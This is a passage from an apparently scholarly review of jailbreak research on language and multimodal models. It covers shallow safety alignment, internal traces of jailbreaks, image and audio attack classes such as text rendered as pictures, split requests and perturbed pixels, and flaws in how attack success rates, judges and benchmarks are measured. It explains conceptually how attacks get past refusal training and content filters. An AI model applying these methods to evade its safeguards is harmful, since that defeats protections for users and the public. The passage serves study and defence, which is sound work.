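| Optimized suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model remained almost as useful on ordinary requests. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the test requests, compared with 88.9% without the limit. This is stronger evidence than any survey offers for its explanation, because Qi and colleagues changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change.

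The evidence comes from two families of small models, but authors now cite it as a general fact. For example, *ShallowDefend* (2026) states that safety alignment in current models is "known to be shallow," citing Qi and colleagues. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens are no longer the start of a refusal. Someone would need to repeat the measurement on these models. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and finds that the effect of the training is spread across the assessment.

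*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that depth also depends on the training method. It measures how much less probable each token of an unsafe response becomes after training. Between positions 20 and 100, a new method raised the average suppression from 3.3, the result of ordinary training, to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. Even ordinary training therefore had some effect deep in the response. If the logarithms are natural, 3.3 means that a typical unsafe token there became about 27 times less likely.

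The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews other researchers' experiments and finds the results compatible with shallow alignment "in selected models and settings". It adds that these results don't show that safety is merely a filter attached to the model.

### Traces inside the model

A model might recognize a harmful request and still answer it. Researchers check for this by looking at the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text.

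Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared how eight open models represent jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Three of the eight were base models, three had instruction tuning, one had lost its safety training, and one had a different architecture. For each layer they stacked the representations of $N$ prompts, each $T$ tokens long with $d$ numbers per token, into a three-dimensional array $\mathcal{X}$, and approximated it by a sum of simple patterns:

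$$\mathcal{X}_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{jr}$$

Here $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the token position and $j$ the index in that token's list of numbers. The value $a_{nr}$ measures how strongly prompt $n$ shows pattern $r$, while $b_{tr}$ and $c_{jr}$ describe how the pattern varies across positions and across the numbers for each token. A small classifier trained on the values $a_{nr}$ could distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and the separation was similar across models.

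If a jailbreak leaves a trace, a detector should find it in types of attack it wasn't trained on. Success on those attacks would be much weaker evidence of a trace if the detector was responding to length or style, which is a real possibility because handwritten jailbreaks are usually much longer than plain questions. A tester could check for this by putting harmless requests into the same wrapper as the harmful ones.

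The results for base models also limit what the trace reveals about safety training. Those models never learned to refuse, so a trace in them can't be a sign that an attacker has bypassed refusal training. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer that clearly separates the two kinds of prompt doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. They intervened on one model, the one without safety training. Skipping the layers with the strongest signal blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behavior intact on 94% of harmless prompts. This is a promising defense, but an experiment on a model without safety training can't show how attackers defeat that training.

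*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) bears more directly on shallow alignment. Chat models receive a special marker where the assistant's turn begins. Reinserting it partway through a harmful response made models more likely to refuse, and a simple linear classifier could detect a safety signal in the representation at the marker. The signal grew stronger as the response went on. This supports Qi and colleagues' claim about behavior, but it also means that even well past the first few tokens, safety-trained models still had the information they needed to stop, though they didn't normally use it.

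### Shallow training or adversarial inputs

The claim that safety training is shallow differs from the broader claim that any trained classifier has inputs that fool it. The broader claim applies to language models because a model that decides whether to refuse is in effect classifying requests, and Shayegani and colleagues open their survey by placing attacks on language models in the tradition of adversarial examples. Better training could largely fix shallowness. If the problem is instead the general weakness of classifiers, better training would make attacks harder, but some would still work.

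Shallow refusals, which result from safety training that concentrates on the first few tokens of a response, aren't the only reason attacks succeed. Attackers can also fool image classifiers, which output a single label and so have no early tokens. Nor can shallow refusals explain how some attacks in Chu and colleagues' tests got past Prompt Guard, a separate classifier that reads only the user's prompt.

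Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks differ from most adversarial examples. Jailbreaks are usually readable by people, the same wrapper often works for many requests, and the attacker wants to draw out an ability the model has rather than cause a mistake. These features suggest a systematic gap in training more than an accident of a classifier's decision boundary.

Qi and colleagues' table is the best evidence for separating the two claims, though they didn't design the experiment for this purpose. Deeper training nearly eliminated the attacks that start the answer for the model, as expected if shallow training was the cause. Optimized suffixes still worked on 18% to 19% of requests. This could be due to the general weakness of classifiers, or 256 examples may not have deepened the training enough. The measured success rate may also be too low, because GCG usually searches for a suffix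 that makes an agreeable opening likely. That is a poor target against a model trained to recover from such an opening, and an attacker who knew about the training would choose a different one.

A better test would give several versions of one model safety training of different depths, then attack each with methods adapted to it, using the same amount of compute for every attack. If success fell toward zero as depth increased, shallow training would explain most jailbreaks. If it leveled off well above zero, the remaining jailbreaks would need another explanation.

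Researchers could also examine the model's internal safety signal when it complies with a jailbreak. A strong signal would mean that the model had detected the harm but training had failed to connect this to a refusal, while a missing signal would mean that the input had kept the model from detecting the harm, much as an adversarial image causes a misclassification. However, the tool that reads the signal is also a trained classifier, so an attacker who knew about it could try to fool both it and the model.

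## Surveys of attacks on models that take images and sound

Many chatbots accept pictures and speech as well as text, so an attacker who can't get past a model's safety training with text can try a picture or a recording. The part of the model that processes pictures is a kind of neural network that researchers have been fooling since 2013, and much of what they learned also applies here. Three surveys cover these attacks at some length: *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), where "MLLMs" means multimodal large language models, and the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues.

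### How an image reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To make the model accept pictures, developers have to turn pictures into embeddings too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe how open-source models usually do this. An encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, condenses the picture into numbers that represent its content. A second network, the projection, converts those numbers into the format of token embeddings. The language model then receives the picture and the text as one sequence. With $v$ as the picture, $x$ as the text, $E$ as the encoder, $W$ as the projection and $e$ as the ordinary text embedding, the sequence is

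$$z = \big[\,W(E(v)),\; e(x)\,\big]$$

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for a text-only request. The main classes of image attack correspond fairly well to these three steps.

**Perturbed-pixel attacks** target the image encoder. The attacker alters an image's pixels to make an adversarial example whose encoder output pushes the language model toward complying with a harmful request, rather than pushing a classifier toward a wrong label.

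**Text shown as a picture** can get past a model's refusal training because it reaches the language model through the projection as picture embeddings. Developers mostly trained the model to refuse requests made of word tokens, so this is a case of mismatched generalization. The surveys' usual example is FigStep, which puts the harmful request in the picture and keeps the accompanying text harmless.

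**Split requests** put one part of a request in the picture and another in the text. Neither part looks objectionable alone, but the model combines them because it processes both in the shared sequence. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) pairs ordinary text with a harmless-looking picture that the encoder represents as something harmful. The attacker needs access to the encoder but not to the language model. Developers often reuse public encoders, so an attacker may already have a copy of a private model's encoder.

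Mao and colleagues report that human judges counted this attack as successful 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, both open models. Their table lists these figures under Claude-1 and Claude-2, with a lettered note giving the real names, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the attack had broken two of Anthropic's models.

One attack can belong to several classes. HADES, for example, puts harmful words into a picture, adds a generated image and then perturbs the result, so researchers who study any of these three techniques could count it as theirs.

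### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Gradient attacks rely on an approximation. Let $L(v)$ measure how far the model is from giving the output the attacker wants. For a small change $\delta$ to the picture,

$$L(v+\delta) \approx L(v) + \nabla L(v)\cdot\delta$$

An attacker can change a picture in many small steps that follow the gradient of the loss, because color values are nearly continuous and a slightly altered picture is still valid.

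Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps the way an image can. The smallest possible change is to replace one token with another, and the new token's embedding may be too far from the old one for the gradient's approximation to hold. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a broader survey, notes that GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, therefore has to combine gradients with a greedy search through possible replacements.

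Images also give the attacker far more to adjust than text does. One widely used version of CLIP takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 338,688 numbers in all. In the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested, the attacker could change at most 30 tokens.

The methods of image-classifier research carry over almost unchanged, but the usual limit on how much an attacker may alter an image (a norm bound) doesn't always apply. The limit makes sense when the attacker has to hide the change from someone. Carlini and colleagues point out that a user jailbreaking a chatbot has no need for stealth, since nobody else looks at the picture. Stealth matters when a third party plants the picture for an honest user to find. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlarmann and Hein in which changing each color value by at most 1/255 altered models' captions, which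 could send honest users to malicious websites. A survey that reports this result next to jailbreaks should say that the limit is part of what makes this attack difficult but is irrelevant when users jailbreak a chatbot themselves.

### The result of 2023

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked whether safety training holds up against inputs optimized by an attacker. They first ran two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. GPT-2 had no training for chat or safety, their version of LLaMA could chat but had no safety training, and Vicuna had been fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. An attack succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The table gives the success rates, which depended heavily on whether the attacker's tokens came before or after the question.

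| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on cases in which they knew a successful input existed, because they had found one by brute force. The attacks still failed to find it, which showed that they were weak. Their low success rate against Vicuna therefore doesn't establish that the model is robust.

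They then attacked models that accept images. Because the image version of GPT-4 wasn't yet public, they used open-source models of similar design. They could easily make these models produce toxic text that the models would not normally write by perturbing the input image. They conjectured that better text attacks would one day achieve the same control over text-only models.

GCG appeared the following month and largely proved them right for open models. Mao and colleagues give it a success rate of 94% or higher on a later version of Vicuna, depending on the judge. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% in the table, because GCG's testers checked whether the model complied with harmful requests, while Carlini and colleagues checked for particular words. But the difference is so large that the change of test probably doesn't explain all of it. Most of Mao and colleagues' figures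 for GCG on GPT-4 are below 2%, though one is 47%.

Image attacks have also become more general. In 2023 an attacker typically optimized a picture for one model and a narrow goal. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) used a single picture against many different harmful requests. They report success rates of up to 93% on certain models, well above those of universal text-only prompts. When they optimized the picture on several models at once, it had some effect on other models too. The 93% figure is the best case and is weak evidence about commercial systems, where a provider can add filters and an attacker can't access the model's gradients. The results do show that open multimodal models were still easy to attack this way in early 2025, nearly two years after the first warning.

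Surveys haven't always reported the 2023 result of Carlini and colleagues correctly. *JailbreakZoo*, by Jin and colleagues, says the result showed that vision-language models "can be easily exploited by NLP-based optimization attacks", meaning attacks developed for text. Carlini and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that the text attacks were too weak and the image attacks worked. The same sentence in *JailbreakZoo* also mentions perturbed images, so the mistake probably came from compressing the abstract. *Large Language Model Alignment* had described the result accurately the year before, and added that images are vulnerable because they have so many dimensions.

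### Three surveys and nearly two schemes

| | Jin and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Text; image and text | Text; multimodal; agents | Text; image and text |
| Image attacks sorted by | Form of the input, or use of a substitute model | Attacker's access | The same classes as Jin and colleagues |
| Image defenses sorted by | Whether the defender alters the prompt, checks the response or retrains the model | No separate scheme; all defenses sorted by timing and by technique | The same classes as Jin and colleagues |
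| Sound | No chapter | Two attacks and one dataset | One attack, in passing |
| Video | No chapter | Named as a gap | Not covered |

Jin and colleagues say they cover seven types of jailbreak, but their chapters describe eight, five for text models and three for image models. In the first image type, prompt-to-image injection, the attacker presents text as a picture. In the second, the attacker perturbs the picture and the wording together. In the third, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and transfers it to the target. The third type describes how an attacker works around a lack of access to the target, so it overlaps with the other two. For example, a picture perturbed on a substitute model fits both the second and the third.

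Chen and colleagues use almost the same three classes as *JailbreakZoo*, which they cite when introducing the subject, but they classify some attacks differently. *JailbreakZoo* introduces the attack from *Jailbreak in pieces* as a transfer attack, Chen and colleagues put it under combined perturbation, and Mao and colleagues call it black-box. None of these labels shows that the attacker needs only the encoder's weights, although Shayegani and colleagues had already included partial access in their scheme in 2023.

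Chen and colleagues' image chapter also includes work that belongs elsewhere. ObscurePrompt and a genetic algorithm by Lapid and colleagues both attack text models, and the text chapter already describes them. ImgTrojan is a backdoor attack that poisons training data with doctored pairs of pictures and captions. Another entry concerns getting image generators to reproduce copyrighted work, where the danger is in the generated picture.

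Several of the perturbation attacks are ordinary adversarial examples rather than jailbreaks, which is a more serious problem and one that *JailbreakZoo* shares. Co-Attack and AdvCLIP, for example, disrupt models that classify pictures or match them with text, and these models have no refusals to get past. The attacks are relevant as background because the same encoders appear inside chatbots, but their success rates measure mistaken matches and labels. Counting the entries in these chapters therefore overstates how much is known about image jailbreaks.

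Jin and colleagues sort defenses for text models into six classes. Only three of these reappear for image models: altering the prompt, checking the response, and fine-tuning. The other three are detecting a bad prompt, adding demonstrations of good behavior, and intervening while the model generates its answer. By mid-2024, researchers had apparently done too little work on these three for image models to justify separate classes.

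Mao and colleagues classify every defense by whether it acts on the input, the output or both, and by whether it uses hand-written rules, machine learning, detection of adversarial inputs, or a mixture. The classification helps an engineer decide where to install a filter, but it doesn't record which kinds of input a defense can handle, so a reader looking for protection against doctored images has to go through the entries one by one.

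### Sound and video

Attacks on sound should in principle resemble attacks on images, because a recording is also a long list of nearly continuous numbers, but there is much less work to review. Mao and colleagues, who cover it best, call research on audio jailbreaks limited and describe two attacks. One, VOICE, jailbreaks GPT-4o with spoken fiction that has a setting, characters and a plot. It raised the average success rate across six forbidden topics, but it is role-play read aloud and doesn't test whether small changes to the sound itself can jailbreak a model. The other, JMLLM, comes from Mao's own group and combines text, pictures and speech.

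The survey's introduction cites a paper by Gressel and colleagues as an audio jailbreak, but the survey later describes it as a set of 210 prompts for exposing chatbots that pose as people. Such a set isn't an audio attack and may not be a jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues mention sound once, when they describe how Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid instructions in images and audio clips. When an honest user asks about the clip, the model follows the hidden instruction. The survey's only audio example is therefore indirect prompt injection under the NIST taxonomy's definitions, not a jailbreak.

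The datasets are just as uneven. Of the 20 that Mao and colleagues tabulate, five contain pictures, one contains speech and none contains video. One of the five, LLaVA-Instruct150K, is a training set with questions about photographs, such as where the skateboard is, and has no obvious use for testing jailbreaks. The dataset with speech, TriJail, has 1,250 spoken items and 1,250 written ones but only 150 pictures. For video, Mao and colleagues only suggest that researchers collect clips from the large video platforms.

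### Whether text defenses carry over to images

Mao and colleagues cite encouraging figures for several defenses, but only for text. Training and prompting a model to put safety ahead of helpfulness cut the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%, and on Llama2-13B from 71.0% to 6.6%. A method that randomly deletes parts of a request and checks whether the model still accepts it cut the rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues give before-and-after success rates for any image defense.

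Chen and colleagues describe a study by Pantazopoulos and colleagues of three vision-language models and the language models inside them. Training the models to follow instructions about pictures undid part of their safety training and made them easier to jailbreak. A developer who adds vision to a safe language model therefore can't assume that the result is equally safe, even if no one doctors a picture.

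How well a text defense transfers probably depends on what it examines. A perplexity filter can't catch a typographic or split attack, because the text prompt is ordinary. A filter that checks the model's answer should do better, since the answer is text whatever the input was. ECSO, a defense that Chen and colleagues describe, converts the picture into a written description so that the language model's existing refusals apply. This seems well suited to harmful writing in a picture, which the description would repeat. It's less obviously suited to perturbed pixels, because the perturbation may make the description wrong.

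JailGuard is the only defense that Mao and colleagues describe as covering both text and images. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and flags the input if the answers differ too much, assuming that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues write that JailGuard outperformed existing defenses on multimodal attacks, but they don't say by how much. The assumption is plausible for perturbed pixels but weaker for writing in a picture, which usually stays readable after a little blurring or rotation. An attacker could also optimize the picture to survive the alterations, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomized defenses of image classifiers. Neither survey discusses this possibility.

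### "Unified" defenses

The abstract by Chen and colleagues proposes "unified defense principles" for text and image models, in three layers:

- When the model takes in a request, check whether its answers stay consistent across variants of the input, and whether the input produces unusual gradients.
- While the model writes, steer its choice of words toward safety and review the output.
- In training, add attacks to the examples from which the model learns people's preferences.

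The three layers appear together only in the abstract. The rest of the survey describes separate methods by other researchers, and Chen and colleagues ran no experiments. Some of the parts have their own support. JailGuard's developers tested its consistency check on both text and image inputs. But the survey's one gradient-based detector is for text models, and so are its examples of training on attacks. DRESS, the main training method listed for image models, uses written criticism and suggestions for improvement rather than attacks.

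The chapter on image defenses would be a weak basis for a unified scheme. Chen and colleagues list AdaShield under fine-tuning, though they explain that it improves a defensive prompt and requires no fine-tuning. They list JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of 28,000 examples, as a defense because developers could train on it. Jin and colleagues also promise a "unified perspective", but they mean that they review text and image models in one survey, a more modest promise that they fulfil.

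To test whether a defense is unified, researchers would have to present the same refused requests as plain text, as writing in a picture, split between picture and text, and as speech. They would run the same defense on all four versions and on perturbed pictures made by an attacker who knows the defense, and report a separate success rate for each. They would also need to count how many harmless photographs and recordings the defense blocks, because people often send pictures that contain writing, such as road signs, menus and screenshots.

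## How surveys measure and compare attack success

Surveys compare attacks mainly by attack success rate, and they often copy the rates from the papers that introduced the attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version of the formula:

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\big]$$

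Here $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $q_i$ is one of them, $y_{it}$ is the model's response to $q_i$ on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bracket equals 1 if any of up to $K$ responses succeeds, and 0 otherwise. A tester can raise the rate without improving the attack by choosing easier requests, a more lenient judge or a larger $K$. The result also depends on the model's version and any filters around it, which the formula does not include.

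Suppose an attack is tried on 100 requests, with one output for each. Sixty outputs are not refusals, but only 25 contain harmful content that someone could use. The attack success rate is 60% if the judge counts every output that isn't a refusal, and 25% if it counts only outputs with usable harmful content.

### The number of tries

An attack that works 5% of the time on each independent try will succeed at least once in 20 tries with probability

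$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

For the same attack, one paper could report a 5% success rate after one try per request and another could report 64% after 20 tries. The second figure is 1 − 0.95^20, but a survey can't use this formula to convert between the two rates because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If the attack always works on 5% of the requests and never on the rest, the rate is still 5% after 20 tries.

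Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack, which samples responses under many generation settings, and 31% for GCG, the optimized-suffix attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this comparison used 392 responses per request for Huang's attack and one for GCG. With 392 independent tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

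Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses per request at each setting. Temperature controls how varied a model's responses are. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The success rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. Most of the apparent advantage of changing the settings came from sampling many responses.

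The test of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem, because the attacks had about 50 tries per question and the baseline with no attack had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain questions 50 tries on Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, they got a success rate of 83%. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for LAA, the strongest attack they tested. The two studies used different judges, and a model at that temperature probably produces a lot of nonsense that a judge could misread, so the 83% may be too high. Still, a new attack that gets 50 tries should have to do better than plain requests with the same number of tries.

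Changing how many responses each attack gets per request can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna: DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, and an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. When they allowed DeepInception one response per request and the rewording attack up to 25, the rewording attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack five responses, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

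### The requests and the model version

Some requests used to test jailbreaks aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forbidden questions about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political questions and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The high success rate on these questions is therefore weak evidence about the models' safety.

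*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes other faults in popular test sets. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that happens to work on that topic gets credit 24 times. Another set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have, so an attack could overcome the model's refusal and still get nothing useful.

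Providers update commercial models without notice, so a model's name isn't enough to identify what a paper tested. An old success rate for "GPT-4" may describe a version that nobody can run any more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, leaves out commercial models partly for this reason. The same problem arises when a commercial model is used as the judge.

### Judges and their errors

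The simplest judge searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. It takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it also counts nonsense and evasive answers as successes. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests. Translating requests into rare languages had the highest success rate under this judge, at 96.0%, and the lowest under a language-model judge, at 2.7%. When they read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

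A classifier trained to score responses can fail on responses unlike its training data. The one Nguyen and colleagues used gave DeepInception a success rate of 0%, while the language-model judge gave it 37.3%. Without human labels, they couldn't tell which was right. Classifiers built for content moderation detect toxic language, so they can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral prose.

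A language-model judge, which follows written instructions, can recognize an evasion, but its verdict may depend on the response's style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety judges on responses in different styles and on responses altered to mislead them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites it as evidence that small changes in style can make judges miss considerably more harmful responses.

Researchers usually check the other judges against human judgments. Human labelers are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. Their instructions also differ between studies. Souly and colleagues looked at how useful a response would be to an attacker, while the labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model was trying to comply, even if its answer wouldn't work in practice. Broken malware could therefore count as a success in the second study but not in the first.

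A judge's errors matter most when they differ between the things under comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single responses, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

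In one example, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For the first model, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the measured success rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the first model is safer, although the models differ only in how the judge classifies their responses. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had a way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance.

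Repeated attempts make it much more likely that a judge will wrongly count an attack as successful. Suppose a model never produces harmful content and a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one of 20 responses for $1 - 0.942^{20} \approx 70\%$ of requests. An attacker who keeps the highest-scoring response may therefore be selecting the judge's mistakes.

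### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

In 2024 three groups published benchmarks meant to make results comparable. Each benchmark is a set of requests with a standard way of judging the responses.

HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, provided 400 test requests sorted by type of harm and a common framework for comparing attacks and defenses. Its judge is a classifier trained to decide whether a response shows the specific behavior requested, a narrower question than whether the text is toxic. The paper also found that measured attack success fell as the model under attack wrote longer responses, so testers also have to match response length.

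JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, addressed the lack of an agreed test procedure by supplying a shared framework and a language-model judge that gives each response one overall verdict.

StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, was aimed at what they call empty jailbreaks, where the model stops refusing but says nothing useful. One paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this and got mostly vague or incoherent responses. They wrote or selected 313 requests that major models refuse and that have answers a person could check, and they scored each response by

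$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and rates how specific and how convincing the response is on scales converted to run from 0 to 1. A response scores zero if it is a refusal or if it is not at all specific or convincing.

To check the method, five people rated 1,361 responses. The table gives the average difference between each judge's score and the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the judge's and humans' rankings of the attacks. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means the judge tends to reverse the human order.

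| Judge | Average difference | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4, asked how harmful the response is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, language model with written instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The negative correlation for refusal phrases is a bigger problem for surveys than the large overestimate, because a survey could still rank the attacks correctly if every rate were too high by the same amount. Souly and colleagues suggest that the correlation is negative because the attacks that best overcome safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so its answers get worse as it refuses less often.

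Researchers have proposed better judges, though nobody has fully replaced these benchmarks. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same human-labeled responses. JADES, a newer judge, was the most accurate, at 92.3% on one dataset and 95.2% on a second. It splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third, while JailbreakBench did noticeably worse. JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time on the second dataset, but labeling every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes. Of the responses JailbreakBench counted as successes in that dataset, 35% were failures.

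The developers of JADES made the first dataset, which could have favored their judge, but JADES also performed best on the second, which the developers of a rival judge made. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model to make the comparison fair, so those five may be more or less accurate on the models their developers chose.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic. Its four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did little better than chance when compared with human labels. But people labeled only responses that the small StrongREJECT model had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out easy refusals and had an unusually large share of responses that judges misclassify. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the number of labels and the share of responses that were harmful. Its results are good evidence that judges struggle with doubtful cases, but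 weaker evidence about their overall accuracy.

The same paper suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. Using more judges doesn't solve the problem either, since the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

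The paper's replacement test set, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 HarmBench requests whose responses were easiest to judge. That raised average accuracy to 70%. It also changes what the test measures, since subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence but no less harmful.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Most attack papers test a bare model, but companies often put filters around theirs. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, a study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested attacks on the whole pipeline. With $F$ as a filter that returns 1 when it blocks a text, $M$ as the model, $P$ as the prompt and $G$ as the harmful goal, an attack succeeds only if

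$$F(P) = 0, \qquad F(M(P)) = 0, \qquad J(G, M(P)) = 1$$

An attack on a filtered model succeeds only if the prompt passes the input filter, the response passes the output filter, and the response is harmful. Xin and colleagues combined existing test sets into 417 distinct harmful requests, ran ten attacks on seven models, and checked the prompts and responses with six filters. Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. Some attacks that had succeeded over 90% of the time on models without filters were among the easiest to catch, because their prompts still stated the harmful goal openly. Filters also caught Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, once the conversation had reached its harmful end.

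A survey that copies the bare-model success rates can therefore overstate the danger of these attacks to a product with filters. Surveys overstate the effectiveness of defenses for a similar reason. Researchers usually test a new attack against a model with no added defense, and they often test a new defense against attacks that nobody has adapted to it. Both practices make the new method look good, so a survey that copies both sets of results gives a misleading comparison of attacks and defenses.

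Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter flags it favors the defender, however, because a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming. PromptGuard caught almost everything, but it also flagged every harmless request in the test, so its detections didn't help separate attacks from harmless requests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was a much better filter, though it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation.

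Xin and colleagues' main results also don't show how often an attack would succeed against the whole pipeline. They report the share of attempts that produced harmful content and the share that passed the filters, but the second share includes failed attacks. If 30% of attempts produce harmful content and 20% pass both filters, the share that do both could be anything from zero to 20%. Chu and colleagues measured this combined outcome when they ran eight defenses together. DrAttack often got past Prompt Guard in their test, but Prompt Guard flagged nearly all DrAttack prompts in Xin and colleagues' later study. The two groups probably configured the filter differently.

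Xin and colleagues used the attacks as released, with a limited number of queries, and didn't test models that use tools. An attacker who knew which filter a company used could adjust the prompt to get past it. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and hides them inside ordinary tasks, already got past some of the filters. Xin and colleagues called their study "the first systematic evaluation" of its kind in the December 2025 preprint, but changed this to "a systematic evaluation" in the published abstract, which is fairer to Chu and colleagues.

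### The objection from Peng and colleagues

In their 2026 revision, Peng and colleagues criticize attack success rate for conflating getting past a refusal with obtaining dangerous knowledge. A plausible but wrong recipe invented by the model raises the rate without helping anyone do harm, while accurate, usable instructions in an innocent-looking answer may not raise it. Peng and colleagues want testers to check whether the content is correct and whether someone could act on it.

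The criticism is right, and StrongREJECT only partly addresses it. Its judge rates how convincing a response is, but a convincing response can be wrong. Checking correctness requires either an expert or a request whose answer is already public, and both are hardest for testers to arrange for the most dangerous requests.

Peng and colleagues are less persuasive about language-model judges, which they say have "fatal biases". Their evidence is a study of fairness tests that wrongly count a refusal as a lack of prejudice. Testing for fairness is a different task from deciding whether a jailbreak worked, so the comparisons with human labels described above are more relevant. They also recommend JailbreakRadar, the test framework by Chu and colleagues, but its judge was one of the weaker ones in Mu's comparison.

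The survey also doesn't apply the criticism to its own catalogue. It reports that WordGame, which disguises harmful words as puzzles, succeeds more than 92% of the time on three models and outperforms other recent attacks. It doesn't say which judge scored the responses or how many tries were allowed, so a reader can't tell whether the 92% measures how often the models provided dangerous knowledge or only how often they didn't refuse.

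### What a results table needs

The table below shows an invented entry for one attack, with enough detail for a reader to compare it with another.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Requests | 200 from a named public set, duplicates removed |
| Model | Exact version, month of the test, temperature 0.7 |
| Attacker's access | Text in and text out |
| Tries | Up to 20 responses per request; one success is enough |
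| Judge | StrongREJECT instructions with a named model, threshold 0.5 |
| Judge's errors | 6% false positives and 10% missed successes on human-labeled responses to this attack |
| Filters | Input filter only; attacker unaware of it |
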